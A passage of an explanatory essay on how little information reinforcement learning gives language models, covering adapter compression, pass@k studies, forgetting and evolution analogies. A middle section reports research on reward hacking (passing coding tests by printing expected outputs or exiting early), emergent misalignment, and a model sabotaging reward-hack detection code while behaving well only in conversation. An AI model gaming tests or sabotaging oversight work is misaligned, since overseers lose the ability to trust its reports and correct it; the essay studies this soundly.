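The team got its best results with on-policy distillation, not by running RL on the tiny adapter directly. They first used RL to train a much larger rank-64 adapter, which then served as the teacher for a student with the tiny adapter. The student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy, and its adapter file was on average about 15,000 times smaller.

The guarantee allows this because it depends only on the final file, not on how the developers found it. In the first stage, 200 updates with 512 rollouts each supplied 102,400 verdicts, and the large adapter gave RL many parameters to search over. The second stage used distillation to compress the result. When the team skipped distillation and ran RL directly on the tiny adapter, the guaranteed accuracy was 15% lower on average. Evidently, RL can have trouble finding a short file that performs well even when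 one exists.

Unfamiliar answers seem a more likely cause of SFT's poor results with 13 trained numbers than the amount of feedback. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues suggested that SFT needs more capacity because it has to absorb every token. But distillation also trains on every token, and on mathematics it earned 10% higher rewards than direct RL with the same tiny adapter and number of steps. The distilled student learned from its own rollouts, while the SFT model copied answers from another source. However, the adapters in the distillation experiment had 3,984 trained numbers, not 13.

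The guarantees apply only to new problems from the same source as the training problems, and Zhu and colleagues haven't shown that files this small would work for much larger models. They did test the models outside their training domains, using separate labelled problems. In nine of the twelve pairs of training and test domains, the guaranteed accuracy was above the base model's score. Training on mathematics helped in all three other domains, and raised the general knowledge score by 25.9 points. A 7,726-bit file learned from mathematics problems can't contain many facts about law or medicine, so it must have changed how the model used or presented what it already knew.

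### Why a sparse change need not be a small one

Comparing weights before and after training provides another kind of evidence. Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) reported that RL changes only small subnetworks of a language model. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues cite this as one sign that RL's updates are small and relatively sparse, leaving many weights unchanged.

It is tempting to treat this as a measurement of information, but a sparse update can take a lot of bits to describe. Suppose training changes 20% of the weights in a model with 8 billion. If the changed weights could be anywhere, listing their positions would take

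8 billion × H(0.2) = 5.8 billion bits,

or about 720 megabytes, before recording how much any of them changed. That is 18,000 times the 320,000 bits that the verdicts in the MATH run could provide. If that run did produce such a pattern, nearly all of it must have followed from the base model, the prompts and the training program, which the receiver could have too.

Conversely, a change to every weight can have a very short description. TinyLoRA alters whole matrices throughout the model, so its update isn't sparse, but 13 numbers totaling 208 bits are enough to reproduce it.

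The size of each change is also a poor guide to how much information training added. If training moved every weight up or down by a ten-thousandth, at random, the model might behave almost as before, but recording the directions would take one bit per weight. Rounding can also make an update look sparser than it was. Saving a weight in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for language models, erases any change smaller than about 0.2%.

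Liu and colleagues (2024) compressed the difference between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version to about one bit per weight with little loss of performance, and took this as a sign that fine-tuning adds little. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that one bit per weight is still a lot. For SmolLM3 it would come to 3 billion bits, 100 times the 30 million bits to which the largest dataset they used to fine-tune it compresses.

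## What models learn from sparse feedback

The 26-byte adapter could only change how a model used the mathematics it already knew, but an ordinary RL run can change every weight over thousands of updates. Researchers disagree about whether such runs also add abilities the base model lacked.

### Success in many attempts

Benchmark scores usually count one attempt per problem. A higher score after RL could mean that the model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now reliably solves problems it used to solve occasionally. To tell these apart, researchers measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a single problem with pass rate p, the chance of at least one success is

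1 − (1−p)^k.

A model has a 92% chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts if its pass rate is 1%, and a 23% chance if its pass rate is 0.1%. If RL raises the pass rate from 1% to 100%, the chance of at least one success in k attempts rises by 99 percentage points at k = 1 but by only about 8 points at k = 256.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights and Llama 3.1 8B. The RL-trained models solved more problems with one attempt each, but the base models overtook them when both had more attempts, usually tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems at least once in 128 attempts. In a separate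 run, RL raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell steadily.

With enough attempts, a model can also get the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on problems it rarely solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 grade-school problems it had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and for five of six AIME problems, excluding one unclear case. The programming results need less checking, because a model is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

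A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) selected 29 grade-school problems that a Qwen2.5-Math model, always choosing its most probable next token, got wrong before RL and right afterwards. With random sampling, the base model already solved them 23.5% of the time on average, and it solved each one at least once in 64 attempts.

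Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what current RL methods can achieve, but they found that distillation can exceed this limit. A Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning beat its base model at every k they tested, as one would expect if the teacher's tokens supplied information that the model's own attempts lacked.

However, whether a solution is "already in the base model" is a matter of degree. The softmax gives every token some probability, so a model could in principle write any solution, but the least probable ones would never appear in practice. RL can reinforce a solution only after the model has written it, so the useful question is whether training can make very rare solutions likely enough to appear.

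### Gains and losses from longer training

ProRL, a 2025 project at the chip company Nvidia, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for much longer than usual. It reported progress on puzzles that the starting model handled badly even with many attempts. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), written by a team that includes several of ProRL's developers, then checked the ProRL model and others question by question, allowing up to 16,384 attempts at each.

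| Model | Solved before and after RL | Solved only after RL | Solved only before RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo 2 1B (mathematics only, 256 attempts) | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Some questions count as gains or losses only by luck, because a model may solve a very hard question once in thousands of attempts and miss it the next time. If RL had changed nothing, luck would produce about as many gains as losses, but ProRL's losses outnumber its gains by more than three to one.

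The main effect was greater reliability. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, the first version of ProRL raised first-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, although the models before and after training both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On three other types of puzzle, the trained model still did better at the largest number of attempts tested. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, it solved 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the original model, but with 1,024 attempts it solved 30%, compared with 40% for the original.

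RL can lose correct solutions even when it rewards only correct ones. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra in 6% of its attempts and with a diagram in 3%, and fails in the rest. Both methods earn the same reward, but the model uses algebra twice as often, so RL reinforces it twice as often. If training adjusts one score for each of the three outcomes along the average gradient, algebra's share of the successes grows from 67% to 90% by the time the overall pass rate reaches 90%, and to 97% at a pass rate of 99%. If the preference for algebra spreads to other problems, the model may stop solving the ones that need a diagram.

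In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that, as measured by pass@256, most RL updates can only cause this kind of narrowing. If a problem's true pass rate is one in eight, the chance of failing 256 times in a row is about 10^−15. More training on that problem can't improve pass@256 any further, but it can still crowd out alternatives. In their experiment, a Qwen2.5-Math model with 7 billion weights went through the training problems 20 times. After the fifth time, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

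A model can also learn to solve new problems while the total number it can solve falls. Chen and colleagues tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of these early in training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When the researchers updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks.

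Those updates included no successful attempts to copy. They made the failed attempts less probable, which left more probability for everything else the model might try. At a pass rate of 1%, eight failures provide only 0.12 bits in total, so nearly all the information about the alternatives must have come from the base model. A refined version of the method raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more of the exam's 30 problems, but its first-attempt accuracy was somewhat lower than GRPO's.

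### Tasks with no successes to reinforce

Stronger evidence for new abilities comes from puzzles that the model could not have seen in pretraining. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted *Manufactoria*, an old computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the factories and wrote new puzzles. On one family of 100 test puzzles, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights failed all 128 attempts at each.

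RL with pass/fail rewards made no progress at first, because no rollout passed. Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed, until the model occasionally solved a whole puzzle. After they switched to pass/fail rewards, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 updates, then rose sharply. The final model solved essentially every test puzzle.

The model failed all 12,800 attempts before training, so its average pass rate was almost certainly below 0.023%. Rising from there to nearly 100% is a change in behaviour roughly estimated at 12 bits or more per puzzle. The 450 slow updates used 768 rollouts each, or 345,600 in total. At pass rates under 1%, the pass/fail verdicts on those rollouts could provide at most about 28,000 bits, or 3.5 kilobytes. The earlier partial scores had supplied more information.

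This is hard to explain as RL choosing a solution that the base model could already have found by ordinary sampling. Still, the model already knew how to program and could follow the rules of an unfamiliar language, so RL didn't have to build the skill from nothing. Training on partial scores did not always work. On a harder family of puzzles, the scores rose a little and levelled off, and the model never solved a complete puzzle.

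Related tasks can also provide a starting point, if they share the right structure. Training first on pattern-matching puzzles prepared the model for the test family, in which it had to detect particular sequences of colours. Puzzles that treated the colours as binary numbers were about as difficult but did not help.

A teacher can also supply the first successes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* used three rounds of training, each beginning with SFT on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at the edge of the model's ability. Across five models, the method raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points on average, while RL alone lowered it by 0.5. These solutions contained far more information than a few verdicts, so the result does not show that rewards alone can extend a model's abilities.

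*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes an emerging consensus that fits these results. RL mostly makes the base model succeed more often on tasks where it already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour on tasks that are slightly too hard for it.

### One example and random rewards

If RL mostly brings out existing skills, it may need very little data. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen2.5-Math model with 1.5 billion weights repeatedly on a single problem. Its score on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, matching the score from training on a set of about 1,200 problems that included that one.

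Most of that gain came from presenting answers in the expected form. Wang and colleagues attributed 8.6 percentage points of it to improvements other than formatting. They also found that accuracy on new problems kept rising after the model had almost perfectly learned the training problem, when the verdicts were so predictable that they provided almost no information. Training the model only to vary its output more, with no reward for correct answers, raised the MATH500 score by 27 points.

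Wang and colleagues conclude that the reasoning ability was already "buried in the base model". They saw improvements in other models too, including one from the Llama family.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5-Math model with rewards that had little or nothing to do with whether its answers were right. Rewarding wrong answers raised the model's MATH500 score by 24.1 percentage points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4, compared with 29.1 for rewarding correct answers.

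A random reward has zero mutual information with the correct answers, so it could not have taught the model any mathematics. Without other adjustments, its average update would also be zero. Shao and colleagues traced the effect to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that removes the incentive to raise a token's probability further once it has grown by a set proportion, such as 20%. A token at 2% reaches that limit at 2.4%, but a token at 90% can never reach it, because 20% more would be 108%. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most often.

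This Qwen model often reasoned by writing computer code, though it could not run it, and it was more accurate when it did so. Training with random rewards raised the share of its answers that contained code from 65% to more than 90%. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, which did not have the same helpful habit, gained little or nothing from random rewards.

Formatting probably explains some of this effect too. The checkers in these experiments look for an answer in a marked box. When Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any box, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark they tried. They suggest that some of the gains from very small or faulty rewards come from learning the answer format the checker requires. Qwen models may also have seen similar problems in pretraining, so a large gain from almost no feedback on Qwen is weak evidence about other models.

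### What training makes a model forget

When RL makes a model lose rare solutions, it causes forgetting on the kind of task being trained, but damage to other skills follows a different pattern. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues cite two 2025 results that favour RL over SFT. Chu and colleagues found that RL works better outside the training conditions, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that it makes models forget less.

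Chu and colleagues, in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, used a card game in which a model must combine four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. RL raised test accuracy from 11.5% to 15.0%, while SFT cut it to 3.4%. In a navigation task, models trained with compass directions were tested with left and right. RL raised test accuracy from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT cut it to 1.3%.

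The SFT data may explain much of this. If every example counts a king as 10, a model can ignore the rule in the prompt and still lower its loss. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) used more varied training instructions for the card game and a box-pushing puzzle, and the SFT models then adapted well to instructions they had not seen. RL in the original study was also helped by a short SFT stage beforehand, which taught the models the output format.

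Shenfeld and colleagues found in *RL's Razor* that the KL divergence between the old and new models, measured on the new task, best predicted forgetting. Among the many ways to solve a task, RL tends to find one close to what the model already does.

In the earlier example, a model that succeeded one time in eight learned to produce only its own successes. This moved it just 3 bits from the original, the smallest distance possible for a model that always succeeds. Learning to reproduce a single long outside answer could move it hundreds of bits. SFT on many varied answers would move it less, but much of the movement would still come from copying their wording.

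Forgetting seems to depend more on how much training changes the model than on whether the training uses RL. In a small test with images of digits, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would change the model least. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. This also helps explain why on-policy distillation can give detailed feedback without pulling a model far from its own way of writing.

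A model can stay close to its starting point on average and still lose rare solutions. Wu and colleagues trained the same Qwen2.5-Math model on the same mathematics problems with SFT and with DAPO, a variant of the RL method GRPO. With 256 attempts per problem, SFT did not reduce the number of problems solved on any of six benchmarks, while RL reduced it on four. On Minerva, RL solved 40.8% of problems with one attempt and SFT solved 36.0%, but with 256 attempts SFT solved 66.9% and RL solved 55.2%. SFT was better here at keeping rare ways to solve mathematics problems, although the experiment did not test whether it damaged skills outside mathematics.

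### How far the gains spread

In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord predicts that models will gain a narrower range of abilities from RL because it provides so little information. He thinks RL can still greatly improve a model's performance on the tasks it trains on. But he expects fewer unexpected abilities like those of GPT-3 and GPT-4, which surprised even their developers.

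His evidence comes from older reinforcement learning systems. DeepMind trained programs to play Atari video games at a superhuman level and hoped that learning one game would help them learn the next, but it usually hindered them. The company's Go program was also superhuman, but it could not have played noughts and crosses.

One reply is that pretraining may not generalise much further than RL from any single example. Pretraining data cover cooking, tax law, programming and thousands of other subjects, so a model may have had plenty of training in a skill that seems surprising. RL usually covers a few kinds of task chosen by a developer. Ord makes much the same point about the range of pretraining text, so the two views differ mainly on what would happen if RL covered far more tasks. Broader RL should bring broader gains if coverage is the cause, but if the limit is the information in each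 verdict, a developer would also need enough rollouts for every added skill.

Small experiments show some transfer. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics did not transfer their gains to other fields. In the paper's own training experiments on a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights, RL on mathematics alone also improved the model in other fields, whereas SFT on mathematics alone often damaged its general abilities. The 2026 compression experiments described earlier also found gains outside mathematics, although better formatting could account for some of them.

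Within a single field, Sun and colleagues measured transfer more precisely. They trained a model to write programs that simulate objects bouncing inside a shape, using 6,000 basic problems of six types. Three kinds of test followed:

| Test | Fully correct programs after RL |
|---|---|
| New basic problems | 70% to 85% |
| Easy problems, one level up | 50% to 75% |
| Medium problems | 15% to 50% |
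| Hard problems | under 10% |
| Two trained skills in one problem | 60% to 70% |
| Qualitatively new behaviour, such as perfectly repeating paths | close to 0% |

Before RL, the model had scored near zero on the combined problems, so RL had taught it component skills that it could combine without having practised them together. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is easier in programming than in mathematics, because a programmer can often merge two pieces of code without a new idea. Even after RL, the model could not solve the problems that needed a new idea.

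These experiments show that, unlike with Atari, RL on one field need not make a language model worse at others, probably because pretraining has already given the model skills that many fields share. But they used small models and a few fields, so they don't settle Ord's prediction, which concerns the largest models as developers spend more and more of their compute on RL.

### What the feedback leaves undecided

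A model can learn from verdicts to choose between strategies only if the strategies have different success rates. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested this by using SFT to teach models to reason forwards, backwards or both ways on synthetic problems, some suited to forward reasoning and others to backward reasoning. After RL on longer problems, the forward-only models levelled off at about 60% accuracy and the backward-only models at about 50%. The models that knew both strategies at first chose between them at random, but during RL they learned to match the strategy to the problem. That choice takes only 2 bits to specify, one for each type of problem.

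If two strategies pass equally often, the verdict gives no information about which one the model used. Suppose a model can pass a coding task's tests either by solving the problem or by recognising the test inputs and printing the expected outputs, and that it solves the problem in 6% of its attempts and cheats in 3%. By the same calculation as for algebra and diagrams, cheating accounts for only 3% of the successes by the time the pass rate reaches 99%. If the starting percentages were reversed, it would account for 97%. The checker and the rewards would be identical in both cases, so the difference would come only from how often the base model used each strategy.

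The same problem applies to dispositions, meaning how a model tends to behave across many situations. A model might write good code because it tries to help the user or because it tries to satisfy the checker. If both dispositions produce the same code in training, they earn the same reward, even if they lead to very different behaviour elsewhere.

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, showed that training a model on one narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated ones. They used SFT to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the answer contains an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including harmful advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no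 such answers.

A control experiment suggests that the flawed code alone did not cause the broad misalignment. When the users in the training examples said they needed insecure code for a computer security class, the answers contained the same flaws, but the trained model did not become broadly misaligned. The likely reason is that secretly giving a beginner dangerous code suggests a malicious writer, while supplying it for a class suggests a helpful one.

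This was SFT, so the examples contained far more bits than 6,000 verdicts could. But pretraining had already taught the model how malicious people write on thousands of subjects, and selecting a disposition it can already imitate may take very few bits. Suppose the model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the writer being malicious, and each example is twice as likely to come from a malicious writer as from a helpful one. Ten examples would bring the odds to about even. Real training does not calculate odds this way, but the arithmetic shows why a large change in behaviour need not require much information. Similarly, a model can pick up a preference for cats from lists of numbers because selecting that preference takes little information.

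Anthropic, which develops Claude, found the same kind of spread in RL. For *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, such as ending the program early with a signal that the test system counts as success. They then ran RL on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training that were vulnerable to these tricks.

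The model's scores on tests of misalignment rose sharply at about the point when it learned to cheat. The rewards had covered only coding tasks, but the model also cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

Adding a line to the prompt during RL that said cheating was acceptable reduced the model's broader misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the tests and rewards were unchanged and the model still cheated on more than 99% of tasks. With the new instruction, cheating was no longer evidence of a disposition to deceive or disobey, so reinforcing it strengthened that disposition less.

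The model that had learned to cheat without permission behaved well in conversations after RLHF on ordinary conversations, but it remained misaligned on tasks where it acted on its own. A model that behaves well everywhere and one that behaves well only in conversations would give the same answers during this training and earn the same rewards.

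## The comparison with biological evolution

Writers often explain the gap between pretraining and RL by comparing pretraining to a brain learning from its senses, and RL with an outcome reward to natural selection. Suppose a fox catches a young rabbit that had sharp hearing and slow legs. Its death removes its copies of the gene variants for both traits, much as RL makes every token of a failed rollout less probable. The rabbit's whole life gives natural selection a single result, which is that it left no offspring. Its brain, meanwhile, had been learning constantly. Each rustle that turned out to be a fox, or only the wind, could correct its expectations within seconds.

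Biologists and information theorists have tried to calculate how much information a species can gain from selection in each generation. Their answers range from a fraction of a bit to hundreds or thousands of bits.

### Three bits from sixteen offspring

Suppose two parents have 16 offspring, of whom 2 survive to breed, so the population stays the same size. If one-eighth of the offspring carried a certain gene variant and every survivor carries it, the variant's share has risen from 1/8 to 1. The gain is

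log2(16/2) = 3 bits.

Selection can't do better in one generation, because it can multiply a variant's share by at most eight. A model with a pass rate of 1/8 that trains on its own successes until it produces only successes also increases their share eightfold.

In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky (2007) uses this example and traces the idea to the geneticist Motoo Kimura. Robert Worden derived a general version in 1995. If each mating pair has N offspring on average, a species can gain at most about log2(N/2) bits per generation in the long run, so four offspring per pair would allow 1 bit.

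In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, a 2022 postscript to his 1995 paper of the same name, Worden explains that these bits measure how far selection narrows the range of observable traits in a species. A species gains one bit if its members go from an even mix of blue and brown eyes to all blue, or if the spread of their body weights halves. All traits share the total, so any one trait typically gains a small fraction of a bit per generation.

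Evolution can gain information far more slowly than the limit allows. Worden imagines a fish evolving a sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20%. All 40 bits would almost never appear together by chance, so he divides the change into ten steps of 4 bits, each raising fitness by about 2%. One fish in 16 has the first step by chance, and its descendants need about 130 generations to become half the population. Ten such steps take 1,300 generations, which is a rate of 0.03 bits per generation.

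Worden also uses his limit to calculate a maximum complexity for brains. If brain design gained a tenth of a bit in each of 100 million generations, no animal's brain could contain more than about 10 million bits of design information, or 1.25 megabytes.

### The dispute over recombination

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay published a model with a much higher limit. A genome in the model has G positions, each either good or bad, and an organism's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles in each generation and the fitter half survives, so Worden's limit would be 1 bit per generation. MacKay also got about 1 bit with mutation alone, but when offspring combined the genomes of two parents, the gain was on the order of √G bits.

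If G is 100 million, the size Worden uses for the human genome, the average organism in a random population has 50 million good positions, with a standard deviation of √G/2, or 5,000. The fitter half is on average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so one round of selection adds about 4,000 good positions. Recombination then reshuffles the survivors' genomes and restores most of the spread, so the next round can add a similar number. Without recombination, the variety soon runs out, and further gains depend on new mutations.

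Worden objects that MacKay never properly defined the information he was counting. A genome of G positions takes G bits to write down, regardless of how many positions are good, and only an observer who already knew which positions were good could count the good ones.

A stricter definition is available. Watkins (2008), in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, imagines a geneticist in prison who can send messages only by breeding fruit flies. She chooses which flies breed over many generations, then releases them. A colleague outside catches one fly, reads its genome and works out what she was selecting for. The information that selection has put into the genome is the amount she can send this way. If a share p of the positions matches her target, and p is close to one half, this is approximately

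(2/ln 2) × G × (p − ½)² bits.

In MacKay's model, the first generation raises p from 0.5 to 0.50004. The formula gives only 0.46 bits for this, so MacKay's figure of 4,000 greatly overstates the initial gain. But p keeps rising, and the information grows with the square of the total rise. After 100 generations at the same pace, a large population that reshuffles its genes completely would have gained about 4,600 bits, which exceeds Worden's limit of 100 bits even under the better definition.

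Worden's other, stronger objection is that fitness is nothing like a sum of independent contributions. A protein works only if its whole sequence folds into the right shape, a chain of chemical reactions fails if any of its enzymes is missing, and an eye needs many parts that fit together. He concludes that MacKay's result, which assumes additive fitness, applies to no living species.

In his own example, recombination can't save much time if each of the ten steps towards the fish's sense organ helps only once the previous steps are in place, because the steps must then spread one after another. If each step is useful by itself, all ten can spread at once and recombination can bring them together, so the fish could gain 40 bits in about 130 generations, ten times as fast.

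Real organisms have traits of both kinds. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, note that genetic studies have found numerous traits influenced by many genes with small effects. These traits are much closer to MacKay's model than a protein or an eye.

### A bound that grows with the population

Hledík and colleagues prove a general limit without assuming that fitness is additive. They compare two probability distributions for the state of a population, one with selection and one without it, and measure the information as the KL divergence between them. If evolution under selection would reliably produce the same result again, while chance alone would almost never produce it, selection has added a lot of information. Their bound is

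gain per generation ≤ k × N × C,

where N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual organisms and 2 for sexual ones if selection acts on the choice of both parents. C is the cost of selection, which measures how unequally organisms reproduce:

C = Σ x_g w_g log2 w_g.

Here x_g is the share of the population with genome g, and w_g is the fitness of those organisms relative to the average. If one-eighth of the population does all the breeding, w_g is 8 for that group and 0 for the rest, so C is 3 bits, the same result as for the 16 offspring. The new bound multiplies C by the population size.

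The multiplication makes sense because each generation in a population of 10,000 sexual organisms has 20,000 parents, counting repeats, and selection can influence the choice of each parent by up to C bits. The limit for RL has the same form, at most 1 bit for each rollout.

The older limits were tighter because they were based on cases where the choices repeat one another. Suppose one organism in a population of 100 carries a new variant and only carriers can breed. The variant takes over in one generation. C and the gain are both log2 100, or 6.64 bits, so the population gains only one bit per unit of C. The other 99 choices of parent add nothing, like 16 rollouts that all end in "42". Weak selection is much more efficient because many slight biases add up, and a population can gain up to N bits per unit of C.

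With an effective population of 10,000 and C = 0.03, the bound is 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, that adds up to at most 600 million bits, a tenth of what the human genome could hold. Hledík and colleagues think reaching this total is unlikely, because some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and changing conditions may have reversed earlier adaptations.

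At 20 years per generation, two million years of human ancestry is 100,000 generations. Evolution could have supplied 100,000 bits over that time at 1 bit per generation, or 60 million at 600. The limit for R1-Zero's 5.3 million verdicts lies between these totals, so we can't use this analogy to determine whether RL gets less information than evolution did without knowing which biological estimate is right.

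### The 25-megabyte estimate

Selection must also remove harmful mutations, which limits how much information a genome can keep. Yudkowsky tried to calculate this limit for humans. He argued that removing a harmful mutation takes one death on average, however severe the mutation is. A severe mutation may kill its first carrier, while a mild one may spread to 10,000 organisms before it kills one of them. He concluded that every useful base in the genome requires the same amount of selection to maintain.

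He assumed 1 bit of selection per generation and one copying error per 100 million bases, and concluded that selection could maintain at most 100 million useful bases, about a thirtieth of the human genome. At 2 bits per base, that is 200 million bits, or 25 megabytes.

Yudkowsky then tested the argument with a simulation, but the results did not match it. Wei Dai rewrote the program and reported that the amount of information a population could maintain rose with the inverse square of the mutation rate, so halving the rate would quadruple the amount. According to a summary of the dispute on LessWrong, the argument was mistaken because one death can remove many mutations, since organisms with more harmful mutations are more likely to die. If the average organism has M harmful mutations, organisms in the less fit half of the population have on average about √M more than those in the fitter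 half, and selection removes the excess all at once.

Watkins had derived the same limit for sexual populations, proportional to the inverse square of the mutation rate. For asexual populations, he found that the limit grows only with the inverse of the mutation rate, multiplied by the logarithm of the population size. At one error per 100 million bases, his formula for sexual populations gives about 10^15 bits, far more than the 6 billion bits the human genome could hold. But the formula assumes additive fitness and applies only to breeding populations of more than 25 million.

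Yudkowsky withdrew the calculation in a note on the essay, but maintained that about a bit per generation fits the observed pace of evolution. The simulations show only that this argument can't rule out more than 25 megabytes of useful information in the genome. Hledík and colleagues found no general bound on how much information selection can maintain. They cite estimates that selection detectably affects less than 15% of the human genome, and expect those regions to contain less than 2 bits per base.

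### What corresponds to what

Writers match evolution with different parts of AI training, and the lesson changes with the match.

| Evolution as | Weights | Update | Feedback | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The genome | One generation's change in gene frequencies | Survival and reproduction | Pretraining gets an error for every token |
| RL | The genome | One generation's change in gene frequencies | Survival and reproduction | RL starts from a model that has already learned a great deal |
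| Design of the learning algorithm | The brain's connections | Learning during a lifetime | The senses and innate rewards | Engineers understand much of what they write; evolution understands nothing |

The human genome is too small to be the equivalent of pretrained weights, even though evolution, like pretraining, comes first, takes most of the time and leaves a learner that can pick up new tasks quickly. The genome can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, while Olmo 3 32B takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so the genome couldn't list their strengths even if it stored nothing else.

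Evolution resembles RL on a language model in that its feedback depends on a whole life, as a reward depends on a whole rollout. But RL usually adjusts skills the model already learned in pretraining, while evolution had to produce eyes, muscles and brains that did not exist before.

Steven Byrnes prefers to compare the genome with computer code. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he uses the example of a program that learns to play Pac-Man. The genome corresponds to the code for training and running the program, evolution to the engineers who write that code, a lifetime of learning to the training run, and an adult to the trained player.

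Byrnes argues that automated search works best for programs that run quickly and are too complicated for a person to write, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can take weeks to run and rest on simple principles that people can work out, so he expects people to keep designing them.

Byrnes's mapping correctly places the dense feedback in the stage where a brain or a pretrained model learns its details from data. However, a genome also specifies instincts, such as a fear of large spiders, that training code usually leaves out. Language models also blur the boundary between the learning algorithm that engineers write and what training produces, because GPT-3 can learn something from its prompt using a procedure that came from training. Byrnes acknowledges this example but doubts that such learning is enough for general intelligence.

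### Learning that dies with the animal

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope gives another reason to separate evolution from AI training. He responds to the idea that AI abilities will jump suddenly, as human abilities did when civilisation arose after a long period of slow evolution.

Pope calculates that a brain making two updates per second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes to make one. In most species, that learning is lost when the animal dies, and the next generation starts again with a slightly different mix of genes. Humans pass on part of what they learn through culture. Pope estimates that even if only one ten-thousandth of what they learn survives, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

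On this account, human abilities grew quickly because culture stopped most of that learning from being lost. AI developers lose far less of what their models learn. They put most of their compute into a few large runs, rather than repeatedly running billions of training steps, deleting the model and starting again with one small change to the code. They also pass learning from one model to another, as DeepSeek did when it used answers from an earlier version of R1 as SFT examples. Pope therefore expects no comparable jump from this cause, although he thinks AI systems that help with AI research could speed up progress in a different way.

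Pope's figure counts updates and assumes that a brain update stores at least as much information as an evolutionary one. At 1 bit per update, a brain would learn 1.2 billion bits (150 megabytes) in 20 years, and culture would keep 120,000 of them. If evolution gains 1 bit per generation, culture is 120,000 times faster. If evolution gains the 600 bits that Hledík and colleagues' example allows, Pope's conclusion still holds, but culture is only 200 times faster.

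A reply to Pope disputes his account of the biology. Long before humans existed, animals had many ways to pass on more than genes. Young animals imitate their parents, mothers pass on chemical signals and useful microbes, and beavers leave dams to their offspring. Monkeys have mirror neurons, cells that respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another do so, and that may help with imitation. If passing on more of what a brain had learned was so valuable, it is surprising that the ability took so long to evolve.

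The reply suggests that culture did more than widen the channel between generations. Ideas and techniques that people copied from one another also began to evolve, much faster than genes, and people discovered things like fire, language and trade through this second search. In a toy example, an ancestor would gain a large advantage by repeating exactly the right 128 bits. Its species may already be able to copy far more than that, but nobody has yet found the right bits.

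Many of the older channels are weak compared with speech. Young beavers, for example, get shelter from a dam but no instructions for building one. Still, the objection shows that counting updates alone can't establish why human abilities grew so fast. If a rare discovery caused that growth, AI progress could also include sudden jumps, although the biology doesn't show that it will.

### Gradients, order and populations

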